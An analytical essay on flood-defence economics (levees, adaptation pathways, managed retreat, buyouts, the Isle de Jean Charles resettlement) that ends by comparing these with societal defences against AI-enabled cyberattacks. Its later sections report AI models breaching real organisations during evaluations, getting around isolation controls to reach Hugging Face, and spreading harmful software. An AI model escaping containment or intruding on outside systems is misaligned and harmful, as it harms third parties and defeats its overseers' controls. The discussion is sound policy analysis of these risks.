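Ouazad and Kahn come closest to testing Kydland and Prescott's example. They followed neighbourhoods in American cities from 1940 to 2010 to estimate how people respond to prices, neighbours and flood protection, then used the estimates to simulate St. Louis under two governments. One commits to its whole levee plan at the start. The other makes a new plan every ten years, taking the existing houses as given. Both aim to maximise residents' welfare within a limit on total spending.

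The government that keeps to its plan builds levees and then lets them gradually decay, because people who expect the decay are less inclined to move in. The government that keeps revising its plan builds more levees and continues to expand them. The chance that a neighbourhood lies behind a levee is 0.46% under the first government and 1.342% under the second. The paper calls this a three- to fourfold increase, but the ratio is 2.9. Even the larger system covers only about one neighbourhood in 75, so the simulation does not show that weak commitment would put levees around the whole city.

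In a simulation of a levee that lasts ten years, protection ends after people have settled. Welfare at first rises by 7% for white residents and 1.3% for Black residents. It then falls below what it would have been without the levee, from the second decade for Black residents and the third for white residents. House prices stay high after the protection has gone, and the cost of moving keeps people where they are.

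These results depend on households knowing what the government will do and acting on it decades ahead. Real buyers may not know or ask whether a levee will last. The comparison also assumes that the first government can let its levees decay while voters live behind them, which real governments find difficult. The work is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and its figures describe one simulated city, so it is stronger evidence that commitment could matter a lot than that governments typically build three times too many levees.

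Lin, McDermott and Michaels (2024) suggest that people also build in dangerous places because they accept the risk to live near a city. They found that along the whole Atlantic and Gulf coasts of the United States, between 1990 and 2010, builders added about as many homes, net of demolitions, in places prone to sea-level rise as in safer ones. Within densely built coastal areas, they added more in the places prone to sea-level rise. Lin and colleagues think moral hazard and poor information alone can't easily explain this. If the only safe sites left are a long way from work, those sites may be worth 6 rather than 8, and protecting the floodplain would then be the right decision.

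### Can a town keep its options open?

A coastal town also has to decide how high to build its defences without knowing how far the sea will rise. Rasmussen and colleagues report that half a metre of sea-level rise would turn Manhattan's 100-year flood into roughly a 20-year flood. If emissions are high, the height of defence Manhattan needs after 2050 depends strongly on assumptions about the Antarctic ice sheet. A wall designed today for 2100 could be far too low or much more expensive than necessary.

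Adaptation pathways are plans that deal with this uncertainty by dividing the decision into steps. The town builds what it needs for the next few decades in a way that leaves later choices open. It also agrees on trigger points, such as a certain sea level, at which it will take the next step. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the sea will rise fast, and the town will find out in thirty years:

| Plan | Cost now | Extra cost if the sea rises fast | Expected total cost |
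|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Low wall, ordinary foundations | $60 million | $100 million | $90 million |
| Low wall, wide foundations | $70 million | $40 million | $82 million |

If the sea rises fast, the town has to demolish the low wall on ordinary foundations but can raise the one on wide foundations. The wide foundations cost an extra $10 million and save $60 million if the sea rises fast, so they are worth having if the chance of a fast rise is more than one in six. If that chance is above 75%, the town should build the high wall straight away. These sums ignore interest. Including it would make waiting more attractive, because the town would not pay the $40 million for raising the wall until later.

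The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for planning and building. If these take 15 years and the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, the town has to start when the wall still has 15 centimetres to spare, or 30 centimetres if the sea is rising by 2 centimetres a year.

A city can also combine different kinds of measures. *Trade-offs and synergies in managing coastal flood risk* (2020) models a city resembling Manhattan that can withdraw from its lowest land, make buildings more resistant and build a dyke. In one example, the city withdraws from the lowest 0.2 metres of land, builds a 5-metre dyke further up, and makes the buildings in between resistant enough to halve their flood damage. It could later extend any of these measures without starting again.

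### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind covers London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from the sea and main rivers in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. The plan leaves the most expensive decision, what to do about the Thames Barrier, until later in the century. Until then, the agency and others are to maintain the existing defences and raise them when necessary, and the agency is to monitor changes in the estuary.

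The barrier is a row of gates across the river that close against very high tides. Rasmussen and colleagues explain that designers limit how often such barriers close, because closures disrupt shipping, affect the environment and make mechanical failure more likely. Barriers of this size were meant to close no more than two or three times a year. As the sea rises, the operators will have to close the gates more often or raise the walls upstream so that the gates can stay open. The number of closures is therefore a useful warning that the next step is due.

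The agency updated the plan in 2023, after a ten-year review. It brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set 2040 as the date for deciding on the barrier's future, so that an upgraded or new barrier can be working by 2070. The 15-year change suggests that the reviews can alter the plan. But changing a date is much easier than rebuilding miles of riverside walls in central London, and the owners and public bodies responsible for those walls still have to fund the work.

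### When flexibility does harm

Keeping options open can discourage useful investment. A company might build a port terminal if it expected 40 years of protection, but not if the government reserved the right to abandon the wall after 20. Homeowners might put off repairs for the same reason. If a district will be worth defending under every plausible forecast, the government gains nothing by leaving the question open and should promise to protect it.

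On empty land, flexibility can bring back the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. If a government says it will decide later whether to build a levee, developers know it might build one. If they build before then, the government no longer has a real choice. Waiting therefore works only if the government also restricts new building in the meantime, perhaps allowing cheap or movable structures that would not need a levee.

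Trigger points could help with commitment if they were binding. The St. Louis Fed distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that set out in advance how the response will vary with circumstances. A trigger can be the second kind. For example, a council could announce that it will raise a sea wall when the sea reaches a certain level, but only if the owners of the property behind it pay their share. Developers would then know what to expect, and the council could still respond to changes in sea level.

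But a future council can ignore the trigger. In the wall example, suppose that raising the wall would cost $40 million and missing the trigger leads to $200 million of flood damage. If the council misses the trigger more than about 38% of the time when the sea rises fast, the expected cost of the flexible plan exceeds $100 million, and the town should have built the high wall at the start. A town with a poor maintenance record, like the one behind the cracked wall in Jakarta, should be wary of a plan that relies on future councils to act on time.

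There is still little evidence of how often governments act on their triggers. *Trade-offs and synergies in managing coastal flood risk* cites research showing that adaptive strategies have the "potential" to improve outcomes considerably, but this describes what good plans could achieve. The Thames plan has passed its first ten-year review, but its hardest tests are whether the government decides about the barrier by 2040 and whether London raises its walls by 2050.

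## Should exposed coastal communities be protected or moved?

A coastal town can keep the sea out with a wall or dyke (protection), raise its houses and live with some flooding (accommodation), move people and buildings inland (retreat), or do nothing and pay for the damage. Governments carry out planned, or "managed", retreat mainly by buying flood-prone houses and clearing the land, limiting building and rebuilding near the shore, or moving a whole settlement to a new site.

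The best choice depends heavily on how many people live along a stretch of coast. In an invented example, a village and a town have seafronts of the same length, and a wall along either would cost $900,000 a year. Floods cost an average of $12,000 a year for an unprotected house, $4,000 for a raised house and $1,000 for a house behind the wall. Raising a house costs $3,000 a year, and moving a household costs $6,000 a year.

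| Total yearly cost | Village of 100 houses | Town of 500 houses |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1.2 million | $6.0 million |
| Accommodate | $0.7 million | $3.5 million |
| Protect | $1.0 million | $1.4 million |
| Retreat | $0.6 million | $3.0 million |

The town can split the cost of the wall among five times as many houses as the village can, so the wall is easily the best option for the town but a poor one for the village.

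### Where do sea walls pay?

In 2018, Daniel Lincke and Jochen Hinkel compared the cost of protecting the world's coasts with the damage that protection would prevent (Global Climate Forum, *Large scale coastal protection is cost-efficient for most of the global coastal*). They divided the coastline into more than 12,000 segments and tested 125 combinations of sea-level rise, economic development and ways of weighing future costs. About 90% of the people living on coastal floodplains were on the 13% of the coast where protection cost less than the damage it would prevent in every combination. Protection was not worth its cost in any combination on another 65% of the coast, but only 0.2% of floodplain residents lived there.

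*Migration, land loss and costs to 2100 due to coastal flooding* (2025) compares protection with both retreat and flood damage. In its model, a government protects a segment of coast if the benefits exceed the costs. Otherwise, people leave once their land floods about once a year. Protection was worth its cost in all 51 scenarios on only 2.8% of the coast, but 78% of floodplain residents lived there. Retreat was cheaper in every scenario on 91.9% of the coast, home to 7.4% of residents. For the remaining 14% of people, the better option depended on the scenario.

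The share of coast worth protecting fell from 13% to 2.8%, probably mostly because the newer model includes the option of moving people away. A wall that costs less than decades of flooding may still cost more than moving a few families. *Economic motivation for raising coastal flood defenses in Europe* recommends protecting more of Europe's coast partly because its analysis did not include this option.

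The 2025 model projects that between 4 and 72 million people will have to move this century if governments build every wall whose benefits exceed its cost, compared with 49 to 250 million if they build none. Protection can therefore keep most coastal residents where they are. But a poor country may be unable to borrow the money to build these walls.

Uncertainty about the sea can strengthen the case for retreat. Suppose a country can clear either a narrow or a wide strip of coast. The narrow strip would cost $10 million in total if the sea rises slowly and $40 million if it rises fast, while the wide strip would cost $18 million or $20 million. If there is a one in five chance of a fast rise, the narrow strip has the lower expected cost, $16 million against $18.4 million. But the narrow strip could turn out $20 million worse than the best choice, a difference economists call regret, whereas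 the wide strip could turn out at most $8 million worse.

Estevez, Feke and colleagues applied this idea to coasts around the world in *Regret-based global coastal adaptation decision-making under sea level uncertainty* (2026). Most of the coastal segments that changed strategy adapted more, mainly by also retreating from higher ground. Flood damage fell by 3 to 50%, while the total cost of adaptation stayed about the same. The analysis assumes that adaptation happens immediately, but real retreat is slow.

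### What do the models leave out?

*Migration, land loss and costs* sets the cost of moving each person at three times local GDP per person, a figure that mainly represents the property left behind. The cost is $6,000 where GDP per person is $2,000, and $120,000 where it is $40,000. A poor fishing village therefore looks cheap to abandon, even if its residents lose as much of what they care about as people in a richer town would.

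The model also leaves out livelihoods, culture and social ties. In the village above, retreat has an advantage of only $1,000 per household a year over raising the houses, and $4,000 over the wall. If leaving would cost each household $5,000 a year in lost fishing and help from relatives, both of the other options would be better than retreat. Planners should find out what residents would lose before they call retreat efficient.

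Leaving out ecosystems biases the model towards walls instead. As the sea rises, a salt marsh can move inland over open ground, but a wall blocks it and the marsh drowns. Counting that loss would raise the cost of protection. The elevation data are also least reliable for small islands and territories, some of which face the largest losses relative to their size. The model is therefore a better guide to the global pattern than to what a particular island should do.

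Governments can pursue some forms of retreat without moving anyone, by restricting or forbidding new building in strips along the shore. *Actualised and future changes in regional economic growth through sea level rise* (2024) cites an estimate that these "setback zones" could halve the impact of coastal hazards in most European Union countries by 2100, although nobody had yet assessed their full economic effects. The paper also argues for retreat more broadly, on the grounds that the rising cost of protection takes money away from productive investment.

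### How do buyouts work?

In the United States, managed retreat usually means buying houses one at a time. *Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) examines FEMA-funded purchases. A local government usually applies for the grant through its state and runs the project. The rules do not allow it to force an owner to sell. After the purchase, it has the house demolished or moved and must keep the land as open space permanently.

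That last condition is the best evidence that retreat avoids lock-in. Once the house is gone, nobody on that plot needs a levee, and a later council can't let a developer build there. However, Mach and colleagues didn't track where the sellers moved, so the study can't show how many of them went to another floodplain.

FEMA funded 43,633 buyouts between 1989 and 2017, about one for every hundred policies now in the national flood insurance programme. The buyouts were also scattered. Half of the 1,148 counties involved bought 11 properties or fewer, and the average project shrank from 19 properties in the first decade to 7 in the last. If a town buys three houses on a street of twenty, it still has to maintain the road and pipes, and the other seventeen households still want protection.

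Half of the projects under FEMA's main grant programme took more than 5.3 years from the disaster to the end of the paperwork. Sellers could be paid well before then, but a family with a flooded house can't wait long for an offer, and if they borrow to repair it, they have a new reason to stay.

This programme funded about 89% of the buyouts, but its money becomes available only after the president declares a disaster. Federal support has also become less dependable. In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities, a separate programme that paid for protective work before disasters. States sued, and a federal judge ruled in December 2025 that the cancellation was unlawful. A council can hardly ask residents to plan around a buyout without knowing whether the grant will exist when they are ready to sell.

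### Does retreat fall on poorer people?

Critics of retreat argue that governments protect wealthy places and move poor ones. Mach and colleagues found that counties that ran buyouts had higher incomes and larger populations than those that did not, perhaps because they had more staff to handle the grants. Within those counties, though, the ZIP-code areas with buyouts had lower incomes, less education and more racial diversity than those without.

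These are differences in averages, and the groups overlapped considerably. The comparison doesn't show whether the poorer areas flooded more, or whether the households that sold were poorer than their neighbours. It is also unclear who was treated unfairly. If officials pressed poor families to leave while building a levee for rich ones, the poor families have a serious complaint. But if those families wanted to leave and couldn't afford to, a buyout helped them, and the people with a complaint are those in poor counties that never applied for one.

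People may have little choice even when a buyout is voluntary. An owner who can't afford repairs may accept any offer. Tenants have even less say, because the landlord decides whether to sell. About 11% of the properties whose use FEMA recorded were rented.

Being unable to leave an exposed coast can be as unfair as being forced to leave. Scientific Frontline's *Over half of global coastal settlements are retreating inland* (2025) reports on a worldwide study of where coastal settlements have moved. *More than half of the world's coastal communities are in retreat*, an article on the same research, reports that settlements moved inland very slowly in places with little capacity to adapt. Settlements can spread inland for reasons unrelated to the sea, such as cheaper land, so the headline figure doesn't show that half the world's coastal communities are moving to escape it. But the slow pace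 in vulnerable places is a reason to worry about people who can't move.

### What happened at Isle de Jean Charles?

Isle de Jean Charles, in southern Louisiana, has shrunk from more than 22,000 acres to about 320. Nearly all its residents were Native Americans, and many families had lived there for generations. High water regularly covered the only road, cutting people off from work, school and medical care.

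In 2002 the Army Corps of Engineers left the island outside a new levee system. Jessica Simms, who led the state's outreach to residents, recalls in the Migration Policy Institute podcast *Precedent or Cautionary Tale?* that the Corps estimated it would cost roughly $100 million to include the island and $8 million to relocate its people. On those figures, retreat was the obvious choice.

Two plans to move the islanders failed because they required everyone to take part. People in Bourg, the town proposed in the second plan, also objected strongly to the newcomers. In 2016 the federal government awarded Louisiana $48 million to try again. The first families received keys to new homes in August 2022, twenty years after the decision about the levee. By autumn 2024, 37 households had moved to the New Isle, a site about 40 miles inland, according to the Louisiana Office of Community Development's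 *Isle de Jean Charles Resettlement*.

The move did make the residents much safer from the sea. Their new houses stand above the level of a 500-year flood, while Hurricane Ida damaged the old island in 2021. But continuing land loss could eventually surround the New Isle with water too, according to Floodlight's *As millions face climate relocation, the nation's first attempt sparks warnings*.

The relocation cost about $1.3 million per household. This overstates the cost of each home, since the money also paid for land, a community centre and plots for other families. But the total was six times the Corps' early estimate for relocation, which is a reason to doubt economic models that assume retreat is cheap, even allowing for inflation and the more ambitious plan. The total was still less than half the estimated cost of protection.

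Many residents are unhappy with what the money bought. *How a 'model' for climate migration became a cautionary tale* (Dance, 2026) describes leaking pipes, damaged floors and a homeowners' association that the state set up even though residents had rejected it. Amy Handon, who moved to the New Isle with her family, said her advice to other communities would be "Don't do it." The bayou there doesn't have the fish she used to eat.

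The new homes may also become hard to afford. At least 70% of the households had low or moderate incomes. Under the Louisiana Office of Community Development's *Substantial Amendment No. 8* (2025), a fund pays for their home insurance for five years, an estimated $697,250 in total. If all 37 households qualify, that is nearly $3,800 each per year. The first families will have to pay for this insurance themselves from August 2027, and the fund does not cover flood insurance or property taxes.

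Leaders of the Jean Charles Choctaw Nation, the tribe to which most islanders belong, object to the quality of the houses and to the rules on who could get one free. They had hoped to reunite members whom decades of storms had scattered, but only people living on the island when Hurricane Isaac struck in August 2012 could get a free house. Those displaced earlier could have a free plot, but none of them could afford to build on it. A charity then built homes there for $229,000 or more, which was still too much for many islanders, and the homes stood empty for months. The tribe's leaders said in 2022 that the process amounted to "cultural genocide". The Center for Public Integrity reported that they were working on a separate plan to reunite the tribe.

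Simms replies that fair-housing law required the state to serve every permanent resident, including members of another tribe and people who belonged to neither tribe. That seems a good reason not to restrict the new homes to one tribe's members, but a weaker one for excluding people whom earlier storms had driven out, since those storms justified the project.

Under the narrower definition used for levees, the relocation has not been maladaptive so far, because the residents face less danger from floods than they would have on the island. Under the IPCC's definition, which includes diminished welfare, it was arguably maladaptive for residents like Handon. Much of the harm came from bad plumbing, strict eligibility rules and decisions made without the residents, which another project could avoid. The loss of the island's fishing and independence, which no flood model includes, would be much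 harder to avoid.

Protection might not have preserved the community either. Nearby Pointe-aux-Chenes got a levee, and residents hoped for a revival, but it still lost its elementary school (Salon, 2023).

### How can announcing retreat do harm?

A government can damage a community by announcing that it will stop defending it, even if nobody has to leave for decades. Suppose living in a house is worth $10,000 a year and buyers discount the future at 4% a year. They will pay $250,000 if they expect the house to last indefinitely, but only about $173,000 if they learn that it will be worthless in 30 years. The owner therefore loses 31% of the house's value before any flooding.

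In one sense the announcement doesn't create this loss. If the sea was going to destroy the house anyway, someone would eventually have lost the money, and saying nothing would only have passed the loss to a buyer who didn't know about the risk. Saying nothing would also have encouraged people to build more houses there.

Other losses are avoidable. Banks may refuse mortgages, so that only cash buyers can bid and the price falls further. Owners may stop making repairs. A $15,000 roof that saves $1,500 a year takes ten years to pay for itself, so it isn't worth buying for a house expected to stand for only eight. If the council puts off its own repairs too, the richest residents may leave first, and the village can decline long before the sea reaches it. If the forecast proves too pessimistic, people will have neglected a village that could have lasted.

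Fairbourne is a low-lying village of several hundred homes in north Wales. In 2013 Gwynedd Council adopted a shoreline plan that expected authorities to stop maintaining the village's defences in about 2054. House prices fell and buyers struggled to get mortgages, even though the defences still worked. Residents had an end date but no new site, and nobody offered to buy their houses as in an American buyout, so it is understandable that many opposed the plan.

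When it announces the plan, a government could avoid much of the harm by offering to buy houses at their earlier value and rent them back to anyone who wants to stay. This would be expensive at first, and the government would have to exclude new houses, as Britain's Flood Re does. But it would be fairer than making current owners bear a loss that most had no reason to expect when they bought.

### What did willing communities have in common?

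The third attempt to resettle Isle de Jean Charles succeeded partly because each household could decide for itself, so one neighbour's refusal no longer stopped another from leaving. Simms visited every week and told residents that she would never try to persuade them to go. They had several years to decide. The chosen site was the first or second choice of 78% of households.

Residents also refused to take part if the state demolished their old houses, so the federal government changed its rules to let those houses stand. This concession probably made it easier to leave, but it weakens one of the main benefits of retreat, because people who keep using a house on the island can still be there when a storm comes. An ordinary buyout clears the land and keeps it empty.

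The Fijian village of Vunidogoloa moved in 2014 after its residents asked the government for help with flooding and erosion. They went only about two kilometres inland, to land the community already owned. They could stay together and didn't have to persuade a town like Bourg to accept them.

In both cases people had watched the water advance for years, moved alongside relatives and had some say over where they went. The greatest difference was how far they moved. The villagers of Vunidogoloa, in Fiji, stayed close to their old fishing grounds, while the Louisiana islanders moved 40 miles from theirs. Two cases can't establish which of these conditions matter most, and a village without higher land nearby can't do what Vunidogoloa did. But they suggest that a government should look for a site close to people's work, and let residents help choose it, before deciding that those who want to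 stay are unreasonable.

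## How far do the lessons of flood defence apply to defences against AI misuse?

A government can try to stop companies from building or releasing dangerous AI systems, or it can prepare people for misuse of those systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares this choice to the one between cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. The paper calls restrictions on building or releasing AI "capability-modifying" because they change what AI can do or who can get it. Adaptation takes AI's capabilities and their spread as given and reduces the resulting harm.

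The paper divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded. One of the paper's examples is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to secret files. The last column shows the nearest flood measures, which are not in the paper.

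| Measure | Example | Nearest flood measure |
|---|---|---|
| Changing capabilities | Train the model to refuse, or control who can use it | Cutting emissions |
| Avoidance | Make staff contact details harder to find, or punish attackers | None, since nobody can deter a river |
| Defence | Teach staff to spot the emails and limit who can open the files | A levee or a raised house |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief gains less | Insurance or disaster aid |

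Bernardi and colleagues argue that control at the source gets harder as AI gets cheaper. The computing to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, points out that AI has only a handful of leading developers while the climate has billions of emitters, so the source may be easier to control for now. But withholding an AI capability usually only delays its spread, whereas avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions permanently prevents the warming it would have caused.

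None of these writers discusses defences that backfire. Bernardi and colleagues come closest when they describe people relying on AI auditors to check AI systems that humans can no longer supervise. The climate campaigner warns against the opposite mistake, treating adaptation as surrender. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a later essay by one of Bernardi's group, mentions flood defences in its comparison with climate but not the levee effect. Any parallel between AI defences and the levee effect is therefore an inference from floods.

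### Could better defences encourage riskier releases?

Bernardi and colleagues say one benefit of adaptation is that society could accept more open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Such models let outsiders study AI, and they stop a few companies from controlling it. But accepting more of them could be a version of the levee effect, and with AI the hazard itself could grow, because attackers can download the models too.

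Suppose attacks cost a country $100 million a year and a new defence stops 90% of them, cutting the loss to $10 million. If the government then allows the release of an AI model that triples the number of attacks, the loss rises to $30 million. The defence still saves the country $70 million a year, and attacks would have to increase tenfold to cancel the benefit. To estimate how much of the benefit is lost, researchers would need to identify the models that developers released only because of the defences, just as they would need to identify the houses built only because of a levee.

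By contrast, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot seems to have been more worried about attacks than confident in defences. However, its stated aim is to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so its limit rises whenever a competitor produces a better hacking model.

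Publishing a model's weights is also harder to undo than building a housing estate. A council can buy out homeowners, and houses eventually decay, but copies of a model don't wear out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor or withdraw a model once it publishes the weights. A country that allows a release because its defences look strong therefore can't take the model back if those defences later prove weak.

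### How is an attacker different from a river?

Unlike a river, an attacker can search for the weakest point in a defence. A company that protects nine of its ten weak points would stop 90% of attacks that struck at random, but an attacker who tries all ten will still get in. A figure for the share of attacks that a defence blocks can therefore become out of date as soon as attackers learn about the defence.

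Attackers also respond to costs, which can help defenders. *Always Account for Adaptation*, an optimistic essay about AI risks, argues that most people get away with poor security because attacks take skilled labour and few targets are worth the trouble, but it acknowledges that AI might change this. In late 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. A typical successful attack cost $168 in computing, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

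Suppose a break-in is worth $5,000 to a criminal. If each attempt takes $2,000 of skilled labour, attacking pays only when more than 40% of attempts succeed. If the cost falls to $168, attacking pays when more than about 3% succeed. A defence that stops two thirds of attempts would then no longer make attacks unprofitable, even though it stops the same share as before.

Defenders can change software much faster than a town can raise a levee, so lock-in should be weaker than on a coast, at least for software that somebody maintains. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by advising organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also advised taking old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively. This is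 a kind of managed retreat, and it may be very hard for a hospital that depends on such a system.

The hazard also changes faster with AI misuse than with flooding. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a model completed, for the first time, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, and that by December two models had broken into a much harder one.

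Cyber defences are also difficult to assign anything like a return period. Engineers can estimate the 100-year flood from records of past floods, but there are no records of attacks that nobody has invented yet. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Sea-level rise makes old flood records misleading too, so the difference is one of degree, but the sea doesn't usually overtop a new sea wall within months.

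Twelve successes out of twelve are also a poor guide to expected annual damage, which depends on how many attackers try and what they do once inside. Help Net Security lists further reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

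### How long is the defenders' head start?

The most capable models are usually closed, meaning that the developer controls who can use them. Defenders can use these models to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something comparable. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time they have to do this an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is temporary, just as a sea wall eventually stops meeting its design standard when the sea is rising.

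In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about 4 months behind on short tests of particular skills and nearly 7 months behind on long attacks against simulated networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind than the estimated range on one of these networks, where it did worse than a closed model that was 7 months older and had not been among the best.

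More recently, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI to estimate that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on that index, is 6 to 7 months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so the newer one doesn't show that the head start has grown.

Other comparisons vary even more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a test where top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But a DeepSeek model scored 73% in tests by the company Vals, against 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model, according to a Russian news report (The Geek, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*). Converting such differences into months requires knowing how quickly scores rise.

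How much a few months matter depends on how quickly people install repairs. In this invented example, defenders take one month to get access to a new closed model and two months to find flaws and write the repairs.

| | Time to install repairs | Ready after | With a 7-month head start | With a 4-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 month | 4 months | 3 months to spare | Ready just in time |
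| Hospital | 5 months | 8 months | Exposed for 1 month | Exposed for 4 months |

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, and researchers can forecast it earlier so that defenders start sooner. AISI's mistaken prediction is a reason not to depend heavily on forecasts. Toner also warns that the buffer would disappear if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

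### Can AI defence strengthen its own hazard?

A model that can find flaws for engineers to repair can also find flaws to exploit. Defenders' head start depends on developers being able to keep their strongest models out of other people's systems. In 2026, several developers failed to do this during tests of how dangerous their models were.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

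In a separate case in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have similar abilities. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* describes a similar breach at Meta.

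The tests were meant to protect people, but their failures harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part, much as a levee can flood the opposite bank. That doesn't make testing maladaptive overall. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and without tests developers would release models knowing much less about them. The incidents are a better argument for stronger isolation than for fewer tests. They are also weak evidence about ordinary defensive use, because the models had reduced safeguards and were told to attack something. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened.

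In one of Anthropic's incidents, a defence exposed a company to attack. A model published harmful software online, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the host's automatic security removed it. One of those systems was a security company's scanner, which ran the software to check it and so gave the model a way into the company. The scanner may still have prevented more harm than it caused over its lifetime.

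Refusing to build defensive AI would reduce the hazard only if attackers' abilities depended on that work. Moonshot's figures suggest that much of a model's hacking ability comes with general coding skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody has independently verified these results, and stricter filtering might have had a larger effect. But if the results are roughly right, a developer that wants a good coding model will also get a fairly good hacking model, whether or not anyone uses it for defence.

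### The case for speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in 2023 for developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they recommend that governments encourage companies to build defensive AI and provide access to it. They suggest that the best models could give defenders the advantage if they find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them.

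Repairing software has an advantage over building levees, because a repair removes the flaw while a levee only holds back the water. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders use a closed model to find and repair 80 of them. Months later, attackers get an open model that could have found 60 of the original 100. If all 60 are among the 80 already repaired, the attackers find nothing. If the two models find flaws independently of each other, the attackers find 60% of the remaining 20, which is 12 flaws instead of the 60 they would have found without the repairs.

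But the calculation applies only to people who install the repairs. A published repair can show attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that takes five months to install it might be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. The repair would be maladaptive for that hospital, even if it made most users safer.

AISI's tests can't show whether defence is winning, because they measure how well models break in, not how many flaws people repair. There are some signs that models also help defenders. After its models exploited a flaw in a piece of software, OpenAI told the maker, and Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations check their own software, including neglected older systems. To judge the effect on risk, researchers would need to know how many users had installed the repairs before attackers could find the same flaws.

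Controlling AI at the source, the alternative to defence, also has serious drawbacks. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium gives inspectors a physical material to track. Toner thinks that trying indefinitely to stop a given AI capability from spreading would become more invasive and less effective as the capability got cheaper. So the weaknesses of AI defence are not enough to show that governments should rely on control at the source instead.

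*Always Account for Adaptation* argues that people stop relying on things that prove unsafe, which is another reason for optimism. The essay says this could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated and sudden. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was an internal one that OpenAI had not planned to release, so its capabilities were at least secret and concentrated. People also learn caution partly from small attacks, and a defence that stops those attacks would take away the lessons, as a levee does by stopping small floods.

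A government could limit the levee effect by allowing wider release only once people have installed the repairs, rather than as soon as a tool can produce them. In the example, the government would have to wait eight months for the hospital, and so would everyone who wanted the model for something useful. It might therefore be better to spend money on helping the hospital install repairs faster.

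## Can dependence on defensive AI make society more fragile?

A hospital that uses AI systems to monitor its network and repair its software will probably suffer fewer break-ins. But it may cope worse when those systems fail, because its staff have stopped checking the results or forgotten how to do the work themselves. If most other hospitals use the same system, a failure will disrupt them all at once, and none of them can stop the supplier from switching it off.

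### Do people stop checking?

Relying on a good tool is often sensible. Suppose an AI system dismisses 10,000 security alerts a month as harmless and is wrong about one of them. Rechecking them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours, so almost any manager would tell the staff not to do it. But if attackers then learn to fool the system and it starts to miss 50 attacks a month, nobody will notice because the staff no longer check the dismissed alerts.

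People can also trust a tool that makes their work worse. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2022), 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was an early model, so the experiment is a poor guide to the quality of AI-written code today. The overconfidence may persist with better assistants, since people can misjudge those too.

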